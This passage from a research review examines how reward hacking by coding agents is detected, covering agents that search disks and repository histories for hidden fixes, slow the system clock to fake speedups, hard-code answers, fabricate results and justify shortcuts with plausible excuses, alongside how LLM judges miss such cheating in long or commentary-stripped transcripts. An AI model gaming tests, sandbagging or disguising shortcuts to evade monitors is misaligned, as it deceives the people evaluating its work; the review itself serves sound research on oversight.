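The two studies differ on when cheating begins. In Terminal Bench, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. In the Wordle experiment, models often played several games before first opening the file with the answer. The location of the exploit may explain the difference, since the "admin" folder is in the agent's working directory and can appear in the first file listing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also reports that agents cheat less when the exploit is harder to find.

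Once a model had cheated at Wordle, it almost always cheated again in later games of the same run. Such repetition can make cheating easier to detect in long runs.

Planted exploits may be most useful for testing other detectors. The log records which runs accessed the planted files, even if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention them. An evaluator could plant the same exploit in short and long tasks and check how often an LLM judge flags those runs. This would give separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity on short and long tasks, which are needed to correct a measured rate of reward hacking. However, a judge may recognise the use of a folder of solutions more easily than an exploit nobody anticipated.

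### Searching for answers that are not there

Both kinds of audit can miss an agent that tries to cheat and fails. Held-out tests assess only the final code, and a log of planted files does not cover searches elsewhere. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied failed attempts by removing the answers from the environment. The tasks were 20 changes to three large open-source projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. The agents had no internet access and could not edit files, and Gui had removed the later commits containing the official fixes from the projects' histories.

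Eight models attempted each task three times, and nearly all searched for the answer on some tasks. Gui ranks the searches by how far they depart from ordinary engineering. The mildest are attempts to find later commits through normal version-control commands or by contacting the project's website. More serious are searches of the version-control system's raw storage for commits that no branch points to. The most serious are searches of the whole disk for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests.

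In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a bug in Linux's networking code. It reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole repository and then return it to an earlier state, so the fix might still be present. It looked for later commits, tried to reach a Linux website and searched the disk for another copy of the source. None of this worked and it settled on its own plan, so an audit of the result would have found nothing wrong.

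Gui found that the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. No model searched for the answer when asked to correct an email address in a copyright notice or add a file type to a list, but seven of the eight did on an LLVM task with one of the highest difficulty scores. The difficulty score is the spread of rewards across repeated runs of the same task, so it is low for tasks that models always fail as well as for those they always solve. The "hardest" problems are therefore ones that models solve only some of the time, and the result doesn't show what agents do on tasks they can never solve.

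The study also does not measure how often agents cheat in general, because Gui selected tasks hard enough to provoke cheating. The results list the types of search seen in each model's three runs at a task, but do not give a rate per run. Some of the listed searches may also be innocent. On a task to repair a faulty build system, every model inspected the installed software packages, and Gui accepts that this was probably ordinary engineering. It was the only such search by Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline. Looking through system directories could be equally innocent on other tasks.

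Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted a shortcut in 90.1% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual with internet access, and in 91.0% after Ludwig and colleagues disabled it. The share of runs that passed with the help of a shortcut fell from 72.1% to 26.3%. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash without internet access attempted shortcuts in 56.6% of runs but never succeeded, so an audit that counted only successful shortcuts would report a cheating rate of zero.

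A model in a sealed environment can still use what it remembers from training. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had already fixed the bug, and tried to download their version. Gui treats the attempted download as cheating but would count writing the fix from memory as honest work. Ludwig and colleagues count code reconstructed from memory as a shortcut, which may explain why some shortcuts still succeeded after they cut off the internet and removed later commits. Neither held-out tests nor a file log can show whether the model remembered a fix or worked it out.

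An evaluator could record some failed attempts automatically, such as by logging blocked requests to a project's website. Searches of the agent's own machine are harder to classify, because an agent can run the same command to investigate the problem honestly or to look for the answer. Gui relied on transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and Ludwig and colleagues used LLM judges to read transcripts.

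## How well LLM judges recognise cheating

An agent that looks for the answer but doesn't find it may leave no evidence outside its transcript. Evaluators have too many transcripts to read by hand, so they use LLM judges. These judges' accuracy has varied widely between tests. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 made one error in judging 290 solutions to clear-cut contest problems. In a test on agents' transcripts, only 36% of another judge's verdicts were right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

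### Prompts, scores and thresholds

METR tested simple judges on MALT, its dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts from software and research tasks. The prompt describes cheating as an attempt to score highly without fulfilling the spirit of the task. It lists examples of what counts, such as modifying the scoring script, and what does not, such as adding new tests. METR splits each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages in every chunk so that the judge always has the task context. The judge returns a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating), along with a reason.

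The evaluator then picks a threshold and flags every run that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more cheating but also raises more false alarms. METR accepts a false-positive rate of 5% because that is roughly the share of runs its staff have time to review during an evaluation. At that rate, its best judge caught 87% of the reward hacking.

Researchers use AUROC to compare judges without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. METR's best judge reached 0.96.

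The threshold still matters in practice because the same score can mean different things from different judges. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) used the same prompt to ask six models for the probability that each of 5,021 responses from six public datasets was reward hacking. With the threshold at 50%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the clean responses and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%. GPT-5 Nano was also the worst of the six at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.82, but many of its false alarms arose because its scores were too high overall, and a higher threshold would have removed some of them. METR's judges rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves an evaluator few useful thresholds.

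### Who decides which runs were cheating

Measuring a judge's errors requires reference labels, and the way researchers obtain the labels affects the result.

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues had a person review every solution that any detector flagged, plus a few others, 27 in total. They checked some of the rest and assumed that the remainder were clean. If every detector missed a hack, a judge's verdict of "clean" would therefore be scored as correct. GPT-5 caught all the known hacks on unambiguous problems, but the breakdown by agent shows only four. A judge that caught just 47% of hacks would still catch all four about one time in twenty.

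METR found its examples of reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores, running an automated classifier and searching transcripts for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack". People then reviewed each example, so the labels are probably accurate. But the search favoured runs in which the agent scored suspiciously well or used incriminating words, and cheating in those runs is also easier for a judge to recognise. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed clean and did not review have the wrong label. That is about 490 runs, compared with 103 confirmed examples of reward hacking, although many of the 490 may involve other behaviour, such as giving up early. These errors suggest that the search missed a good deal of reward hacking, but they do not directly affect METR's figures for its judges, because it tested the judges only on reviewed runs.

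Wrong labels can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a panel of LLM judges read 40 runs that the researchers had selected as examples of compliance and flagged two. Both were real hacks that an audit of the executed code had missed, so false alarms fell from two in 40 to none in 38. With so few clean runs, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 9%.

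### Obvious and subtle cheating

Researchers often get examples of bad behaviour by telling a model to misbehave. To get examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) for its MALT dataset, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them selectively or imitate a weaker model. Another model then edited the instructions out of the recorded reasoning. The dataset contains 1,505 of these runs. METR warns that they are often obvious and that an agent acting on its own might be much subtler. High accuracy on them would therefore not show that a judge can catch real sandbagging.

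The warning applies less directly to MALT's reward-hacking examples, which are all unprompted because METR found that telling models to hack did not work very well. The judges did better on these examples than on the prompted sandbagging examples, where the best judge caught 78% at the same false-positive rate. One likely reason is that an agent usually has to write code to hack the scoring, whereas sandbagging can look like ordinary failure.

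The judges sometimes missed even blatant hacks. In one MALT run, an agent that had to speed up a program replaced the system clock with one that ran a thousand times slower, to make the program seem a thousand times faster. The code included a comment that this would reduce the time the scorer measured. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not mocked any timers.

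Newer judges do better on the same data. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's test in October 2026 with two of its original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the prompt as close to METR's as they could. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused the task.

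OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a press summary that appears to describe the same study, gives GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking as 98%. METR reported 87% for its best judge, which was also GPT-5. METR ran the model without extended reasoning, which may explain part of the gap.

These results come from cheating that METR had already found. Patronus AI designed its TRACE benchmark to make cheating harder to recognise. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write 517 realistic coding sessions with simulated tools, averaging 26 turns. The agent cheats in 268 of them. The instructions asked for hacks that emerge gradually and require critical thinking to detect. Each clean session avoids a specific hack in a way that takes effort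 to recognise as innocent. Three software engineers reviewed the generated sessions and accepted about 81% of them.

GPT-5.2, the best judge that Deshpande and colleagues tested, scored 45% when it read one session at a time. They call this score the "detection rate", but it is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and clean sessions, rather than the share of hacks caught. Each F1 score combines the share of that group that the judge identified with the share of its verdicts for that group that were right. With TRACE's mix of sessions, a judge would score about 45% if it caught one hack in eight and raised no false alarms, or if it caught every hack but also flagged 89% of the clean sessions. The score shows that GPT-5.2 did badly, since random guessing would give about 50%, but not whether it would undercount or overcount cheating.

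The panel of judges in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* read full trajectories and caught 21 of 33 hacks, or 64%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 47% and 78%.

A judge may also accept the agent's account too readily. Hall and Thompson describe how METR used AI models to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts and other records in its investigation of a hack involving the company Hugging Face. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An agent that presents its shortcut as legitimate, sincerely or not, could be especially hard for such a judge to catch.

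### False alarms when cheating is rare

When cheating is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5 as an agent shows. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%), and its judge missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the other runs. These figures imply that the judge caught 15 hacks and raised about 35 false alarms, giving a measured rate of about 6.4%, nearly three times the rate METR found. With these error rates, the judge would overcount whenever the true rate was below about 22%.

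Whether a published figure overcounts or undercounts cheating therefore depends on what happens after such a judge flags a run. If people review every flag and discard the false alarms, the only remaining errors are missed cases, so the published rate is too low. METR and Gabor and colleagues both review flags this way. If nobody reviews the flags and cheating is rare, the published rate is likely to be too high.

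Reviewing flagged runs takes a lot of work at scale. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 correct flags, so reviewers would spend three-fifths of their effort on clean runs. At 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would correspond to cheating in about 3.3% of runs.

Hall and Thompson conclude that current judges are unsuitable when almost every case must be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. When cheating is rare, however, these estimates are reliable only if the evaluator knows the judge's false-positive rate precisely enough to correct for it.

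### When high sensitivity means little

A judge can have high sensitivity without recognising cheating at all. If it flags 80% of runs at random, it will flag about 80% of the cheating runs. A study that reports only sensitivity would not show that this judge flags runs at random.

Comparing each cheating run with a clean version of the same run exposes the problem. Ideally the two versions have the same task, the same agent and nearly the same text, and differ only in the cheat. Suppose a judge reads 100 such pairs and gives these verdicts:

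| Verdict on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags only the cheating version | 30 |
| Flags both versions | 50 |
| Flags only the clean version | 5 |
| Flags neither version | 15 |

The judge flagged 80 of the 100 cheating versions, a sensitivity of 80%, but it also flagged 55 of the 100 clean ones. In the 50 pairs where it flagged both versions, something other than the cheat probably triggered the flag, such as an unusual test setup. The difference between the two rates, 25 percentage points, is therefore a better measure than sensitivity of how much the cheat itself influenced the verdict. This difference is the s − f in the correction formula.

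*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test close to this design. Its detector, which relies mostly on an LLM judge, looks for agents that reach the right answer without doing the work. The most common form is fabrication, where the agent reports a value that matches the reference answer although no code it ran produced the value and nothing it read contained it. The researchers first checked the flags by hand and upheld all 14 against Claude Sonnet and all 49 against GPT-Sol. False alarms were therefore rare among those flags, but this check cannot find cases the detector missed.

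To look for missed cases, the researchers inserted the reference answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the answer, and 2 of the 45 in which executed code wrote it. This difference of 90 percentage points is strong evidence that the detector was responding to the missing work and not just to a correct answer. However, the test covers only one kind of cheating, and an inserted answer may be easier to spot than one an agent has tried to justify.

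Real hacked runs have no exact clean counterpart, but researchers can look for a close match. In *RH-Detect*, Quan and colleagues matched the 286 MALT runs with hacking or sabotage to 286 reviewed clean runs, using the same task and model where possible. This matching stops a judge from gaining credit for noticing that some tasks or models are more prone to cheating.

### What the judge gets to read

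In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues gave the judge the problem statement and the agent's final solution file, but not the transcript, and asked whether the solution was reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. This makes judging much easier, because a contest solution is short and hard-coded answers are visible in it. GPT-5's only two misses in the study involved a problem with an incorrect test case. Because the judge could not see the tests, code written to match the faulty one may have looked like an honest mistake.

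Judges can detect hacking better when they see several runs at once. Deshpande and colleagues asked judges to pick out the hacked sessions from groups of five or ten TRACE sessions, and GPT-5.2's best score rose from 45% to 63%. The judges did better when a group contained more clean sessions, presumably because they could see what ordinary work looked like. They still had much more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than with hacks recognisable from the form of the code. Human reviewers did not show this difference.

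This method would suit training coding agents, since developers often collect several attempts at the same task anyway. It may work less well when cheating is common, because if most attempts use the same shortcut, an honest attempt could stand out instead. Deshpande and colleagues could fit at most ten sessions within the context windows of several judges, so groups of long runs would have to be smaller.

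Some evidence is missing from any transcript. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) records what happens on the machine that hosts the evaluation, including which files the scorer received and where the score came from. In one theorem-proving run, an agent tried to tamper with a stored build of the project, but the altered files never reached the scorer. The run succeeded instead because a setting in the submitted code switched off part of the proof checker. The host's records show which of these two tricks affected the score.

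Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 144 runs, some honest and some cheating. It reached no verdict in 18 runs and was right in 96% of the rest. If those 18 count as errors, its accuracy is 84%. They also gave an LLM the task, the agent's transcript and the final result, but none of the host's records, and its accuracy was 36%.

This comparison probably exaggerates how little a transcript reveals. Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where analysing the task files could not settle whether the agent had cheated, so a verdict requires evidence from the run. Some of the honest runs consisted of a program executing the task's official solution, which a judge could easily mistake for an agent copying the answer. Missing evidence alone should push a judge's accuracy towards that of a guess, not below it. An accuracy of 36% suggests either bad luck in a small sample or a mismatch between the judge's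 definition of cheating and the one used for the labels.

The effect of including the agent's reasoning text varies between judges. In *RH-Detect*, removing it lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950, made no difference to GPT-5 Nano, and raised the AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, from 0.779 to 0.849. The extra text may have distracted the small model or persuaded it. Quan and colleagues also had a model quote the most suspicious passages and the judge score only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.958 when it chose its own passages, almost as high as with the full text, but only 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose them.

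### Training a cheap detector

Large models are expensive to run on every transcript, so a small model trained for the task is an attractive alternative. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on labelled examples to answer only "yes" or "no". When the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, its AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.997, higher than any of the large models scored on the full set.

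Most of this gain disappeared on unfamiliar data. Quan and colleagues repeated the training six times, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. The average AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.895. On MALT it rose from 0.881 to 0.937, and on TRACE from 0.716 to 0.742. On School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks whose prompts describe a flawed scoring rule, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

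The near-perfect score therefore comes largely from features of the particular datasets, such as recurring task templates or the way their creators produced the clean examples. The trained detector also assigned higher confidence to some of its wrong answers, so its scores are a poor guide to the probability of cheating, and a threshold chosen on familiar data may not work on other data. A detector trained on past hacks will probably do worse on new ones.

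### Why the results differ

The table shows the main differences between four of the tests. Their results use different measures, so the last column is not a ranking.

| Test | What the judge read | Cheating | Clean examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | Final solution file | Natural, mostly hard-coded answers | Contest solutions, mostly unreviewed | No misses and one false alarm on unambiguous problems |
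| METR | Transcript in chunks | Natural, found partly by keyword | Ordinary runs, reviewed | 87% caught at 5% false positives |
| Deshpande and colleagues | One synthetic session | Written to be subtle | Written to look suspicious | Macro F1 of 45% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Transcript and final result | Replays of real exploits | Official solutions and guided honest runs | 36% accuracy |

The strength of the judge explains only part of the spread in scores. On EvilGenie's unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors and did slightly better than the newer GPT-5. Weak judges are clearly worse, as GPT-5 Nano's false alarms show, but the low scores on TRACE came from some of the best models available at the time.

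The kind of data has a larger effect on good judges. In *RH-Detect*, the four strongest judges that covered every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four datasets, and their sensitivity was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE contain agents using tools over many turns, while much of the other data consists of short answers. Quan and colleagues caution that the two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks, kinds of cheating, labels and length, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the drop. Measuring the effect of length requires tests that vary only length.

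The threshold accounts for some of that drop. GPT-5 Nano, the worst judge overall, was the most accurate of the five on MALT and TRACE, at 83.0%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked those runs better but was slightly less accurate, at 82.5%. A threshold that suited short answers was apparently too strict for agents' transcripts, so the judges that rarely gave high scores missed more cheating. Their ranking also got worse, so a better threshold would reverse only part of the drop.

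The instructions and scoring method may affect judges' results as much as the data does. *RH-Detect* includes all 517 TRACE sessions, and its judges did far better on them than GPT-5.2 had. Llama 4 Maverick, an older model, was right on 81.2% of the MALT and TRACE runs combined. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have been right on at least 65% of the TRACE sessions, which would give a macro F1 above 60%. GPT-5.2 scored 45% on the same sessions when it read them one at a time. Since a weaker judge did better on identical sessions, most of the difference must come from how the two studies posed the question and processed the answers.

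Definitions can shift the results by a similar amount. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions as reward hacking in the strict sense, but 25.3% if heuristic solutions are included. Heuristic solutions pass many of the tests without solving the general problem, for example by returning zero for every large input. Gabor and colleagues suggest that METR's judge may have had more false alarms than theirs because its prompt did not separate out such heuristics. A judge and a labeller who classify heuristic solutions differently will often disagree, even if the judge understands the solutions correctly.

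An evaluator therefore cannot use a judge's error rates from one of these studies to correct a cheating rate measured in another setting. Suppose a judge flags 10% of an agent's runs. The true cheating rate would be just under 10% with GPT-5's error rates on EvilGenie's unambiguous problems, about 7% with the error rates from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and about 16% with those of the panel that caught 21 of 33 hacks.

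## What happens to detection as transcripts grow

LLM judges usually do worse on longer transcripts. They miss more bad behaviour, and some also rate clean runs as more suspicious. But most of the evidence comes from transcripts that researchers lengthened artificially, or from judges looking for ordinary mistakes. Few experiments have tested how well judges detect cheating in runs that are long because the task was long.

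### Contest problems and large repositories

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. They took 103 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In one version of each task, a test expects a wrong value, and in another, the tests require two different results from the same input. The instructions tell the agent to leave the tests alone and to stop if it finds a flawed one, so any pass is a sign of cheating.

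This design labels the runs without anyone first finding the cheating, a step METR's dataset required. An agent could pass by honestly misreading the description, but this seems rare, because agents almost never passed when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repository tasks with a wrong expected value, but on only 2.9% of the contest problems altered in the same way. Detection was much worse on the repository tasks. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 judge the transcripts of passing runs, 193 from contest problems and 2,371 from repositories. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but on repository tasks Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. If the true cheating rate were 76%, a judge that caught 42% to 65% of cases and raised no false alarms would report a rate between 32% and 49%.

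The judges were told to answer "cheating" when unsure, so their instructions did not make them too reluctant to flag cheating. Zhong and colleagues also ran the judges on the unaltered benchmarks and checked some of the flagged runs by hand. Most of the runs they checked were real cheating, so the flag rate on those benchmarks is only an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

### Length, complexity and excuses

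Length may explain part of the drop in sensitivity, but Zhong and colleagues do not break down their results by transcript length. Agents could take up to 50 turns on a repository task, only twice the limit of 25 on a contest problem. The difference in tokens may be larger, because exploring a repository can produce a lot of output per turn.

The repository code is also harder to judge. A judge can compare a short contest solution with an exact description of what it should return, but on a repository task it may have to decide whether changes to several files contradict a loosely written bug report. That judgment would be difficult even in a short transcript. The mix of agents probably differs too, since GPT-5 cheated often on repositories and rarely on contest problems.

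Some agents also gave plausible excuses. One task was to stop Django, a web framework, from using two outdated setting names when it connects to a MySQL database. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when both names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, the judge, accepted this because the code supported both names, although preferring the old one defeats the purpose of the task. The judge had been specifically warned about this excuse in its instructions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented the justification or misunderstood the task.

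A model's excuse for a reward hack can mislead a judge even in a short transcript. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate on reward hacks when the model adds an explanation to its code.

An agent's commentary can also help a judge detect hacking. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to exploit command-line tasks and collected 3,632 successful hacks. With the full transcripts, a GPT-5.4 judge caught 82% of the hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. It caught 62% after the researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and 44% after they deleted all commentary, leaving only the tool calls and their results. Deleting commentary shortens a transcript, so a shorter transcript can be harder to judge.

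The size of this effect may not carry over to other settings. The agents had been told to hack, so their commentary was probably more candid than usual. The researchers also left the commentary in the clean runs. Removing it there too would probably have changed the judge's scores for those runs and the threshold that gives 5% false positives.

### Choosing the better of two runs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, measured accuracy at different lengths. Their benchmark, released in April 2026, contains 1,171 pairs of runs by tool-using agents. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task, and the judge must pick the better one, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Reward models that score one run at a time declined more gradually. (A reward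 model is a model trained to score another model's work.)

The 32,000 tokens probably refer to both runs together, because the longest single run has fewer than 30,000. If so, the sharp drop appears when each run has around 16,000 tokens, which is short for a coding agent. But few pairs can be that long, since the average run has fewer than 7,000 tokens in every category, so the results for the longest inputs may be unreliable.

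When the pairs are grouped by number of turns instead, LLM judges did better on the longest runs than on the shortest. They were right on 60% of pairs with one to five turns, 72% with 16 to 20 turns and 66% with more than 30. The kinds of task also change with length, which makes both trends hard to interpret. For example, tasks where the available tools are of no use average two turns, while the hardest planning tasks average 21.

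A judge that loses track of a long transcript should still be right 50% of the time by chance. Accuracy well below that suggests the judge consistently prefers the worse run. Wang and colleagues describe several such preferences. Judges rewarded unnecessary tool use, apparently treating it as effort, and often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a run if many harmless turns came before it. A similar bias could keep a judge from penalising an agent that works honestly for hours and then cheats.

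The benchmark does not test that directly, because it grades general quality, including planning, recovery from errors and refusal of unsafe requests. Only some of the worse runs contain anything like cheating, such as invented tool results. The judge must always choose one run, so the results can't provide the sensitivity or false-positive rate that the correction formula needs.

### Adding ordinary activity to a transcript

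Researchers isolate the effect of length by padding a transcript whose correct label they know with ordinary activity. The bad behaviour stays the same, so any systematic change in the judge's verdicts must come from the added material.

When researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program added 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity to transcripts, frontier models missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that judges' suspicion of clean runs also rose with length, which raises the measured rate, while missed actions lower it.

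The effect of a given multiple depends on the judge's miss rate on the original transcripts. A judge that missed 1% of harmful actions in those transcripts would miss 2% to 30% in the longer ones, while a judge that missed 30% would miss at least 60%. Both experiments tested actions that harm the user, and judges may respond differently to reward hacking.

Judges also differ in how accurate they are on long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two of seven judges were nearly perfect on short synthetic sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. An evaluator could easily choose such a judge by mistake, because common tests are short. The longest session in the TRACE benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues has only 49 messages.

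Routine padding may understate how hard long runs are to judge, because it adds few of the innocent but suspicious-looking events that are more common in naturally long runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) examined 50 failed runs in which annotators had marked 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, although only one error in each run was critical. Longer runs contained more errors, and the agents later repaired more than half of them. A judge has to rule out the other errors to find the critical one.

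Padding can also overstate the difficulty of detection. In a real run, later steps depend on earlier ones, so the extra text can help a judge understand what the agent is doing. A naturally long run may also contain more traces of a hack, which padding does not add. Yang and colleagues compared their padded runs with the originals and found that, in most test settings, the longest padded runs had a very different mix of actions.

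*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared natural, padded and compressed versions of tasks, but it tested agents doing the tasks, not judges reading the transcripts. Padding lowered the agents' success rate, but success fell with each doubling of the number of steps at about the same pace as in the natural version. The study attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps rather than the amount of text. If the same is true of judges, padding experiments may miss the main reason judges fail on long runs.

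### Runs that are naturally long

The most detailed evidence on naturally long runs concerns mistakes rather than cheating. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected real agent runs of up to 200 steps, had people mark the first mistake in each, and then asked six models to find it. On repair tasks from SWE-bench, the best model found the exact step in 27% of the failed runs. On much shorter runs from BixBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics analyses, the best model found it in 63%. Within each benchmark, the models' errors were also largest on the longest runs.

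Finding an exact step gets harder as runs get longer, even if the judge reads just as well. A random guess is right one time in 10 in a 10-step run and one time in 200 in a 200-step run. *TRAJDEBUG* found that accuracy at locating the critical error fell with length, but that doesn't by itself show that judges read long runs less well. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges' accuracy at finding the first error fell more than their accuracy at grading individual steps, which supports the explanation that having more steps to choose from makes the task harder.

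Accuracy does not always decline with length. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relationship between the two in one dataset, but that test used a small judge, and its longest category began at only 2,000 tokens.

A cheating detector only has to decide whether a run contains a problem, not where it is. Rahman and colleagues conclude that this judgment does not get harder as runs get longer. They point out that the best F1 score was about 88% on Terminal Bench and only 70% on SWE-bench, although runs on the two benchmarks are similarly long.

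F1 is a poor basis for that conclusion because it depends on the share of runs that contain a mistake. About 75% of the Terminal Bench runs did, compared with 51% of the SWE-bench runs. A judge that flagged every run would score 86% on Terminal Bench and 68% on SWE-bench, close to the best judges' scores. On BixBench, where 37% of runs contained a mistake, flagging every run would score only 54%, while the best judge scored 80%.

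Sensitivity and the false-positive rate do not depend on the share of faulty runs in this way. The table gives approximate values for two judges, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Benchmark | Average steps | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | BixBench | 10 | 79% | 11% | 68 points |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench | 28 | 82% | 55% | 27 points |
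| GPT-5.5 | Terminal Bench | 33 | 98% | 80% | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BixBench | 10 | 58% | 0% | 58 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench | 28 | 32% | 17% | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal Bench | 33 | 92% | 51% | 41 points |

All six judges separated faulty runs from clean ones best on BixBench, the benchmark with the shortest runs. They flagged faulty runs more often than clean ones by 45 to 68 percentage points there, and by 15 to 41 points on the other two benchmarks. Much of the decline came from false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught a larger share of faulty runs on the benchmarks with longer runs, but only because it flagged most runs, faulty or clean. If judges of cheating behave similarly, the measured rate of cheating in long runs could be too high when cheating is rare.

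These figures are consistent with length making detection harder, but do not prove it. The benchmarks differ in subject and in the kinds of mistakes agents make, and BixBench contributes only 102 runs. A test within one benchmark would have to compare these two rates on its short and long runs.

However, the detection rate did not generally fall with length in a small experiment on sandbagging, which is closer to cheating. GPT-4.1 mini reviewed METR's sandbagging transcripts, none longer than 150,000 tokens, and the share it caught rose with length for one kind of sandbagging. Nearly all of the agents had been told to underperform, so this may not hold for cheating that arises naturally.

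### Reading in stages

Splitting a long transcript into pieces, as METR does, can help a judge. In the same sandbagging experiment, GPT-4.1 mini read 20 messages at a time, and each run received the highest score given to any of its pieces. The model caught many cases it had missed when reading the whole transcript and flagged no clean runs, so false alarms did not accumulate across the pieces.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that splitting a transcript into pieces of fixed length can separate an action from its result and lead to wrong verdicts, but it does not measure how often this happens. Splitting also cannot help when a hack is recognisable only from steps that end up in different pieces.

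Another approach is to separate collecting evidence from judging it. Yang and colleagues had one model extract the relevant facts from the transcript and another judge only that extract. This largely restored the difference in suspicion between bad and clean runs. However, they wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation. An evaluator who doesn't know how an agent might cheat would need a more general prompt, which may work less well.

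A judge can also search the record repeatedly. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested this on 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. The judge had to identify what first went wrong and could open files as needed. After its initial answer, the researchers prompted it three more times to challenge that answer and look for evidence it had not examined. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, both methods raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so the instruction to search made no difference.

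The benefit of the extra prompts seems to depend on how much the judge has left unread. On another set of records, with a median length of 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 had read only about 24,000 tokens of evidence by the end of the search. On much shorter records, little was left to find, and the prompts often led the judge to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

A judge repeatedly told to look for cheating may eventually report some in a clean run. This is a concern for cheating detection, where many runs may be clean. The experiment by Raj and colleagues did not test for this, because every run in it had failed and there was always something to find. Testing the method on clean runs would show whether the gain in sensitivity outweighs the extra false alarms.

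More structured methods also help, but their accuracy on long runs remains low. *CodeTracer* (2026), a system for tracing failures in coding agents' runs, outperformed a simpler version of itself by 1.2 points on runs of up to 15 steps and by 5.1 points on runs of more than 40. *DeFA* (2026), which uses the dependencies between steps to locate a failure, outperformed the methods it was compared with at every length, but it found the exact step in 46% of runs with 11 to 32 steps and only 17% of runs with 33 to 130.

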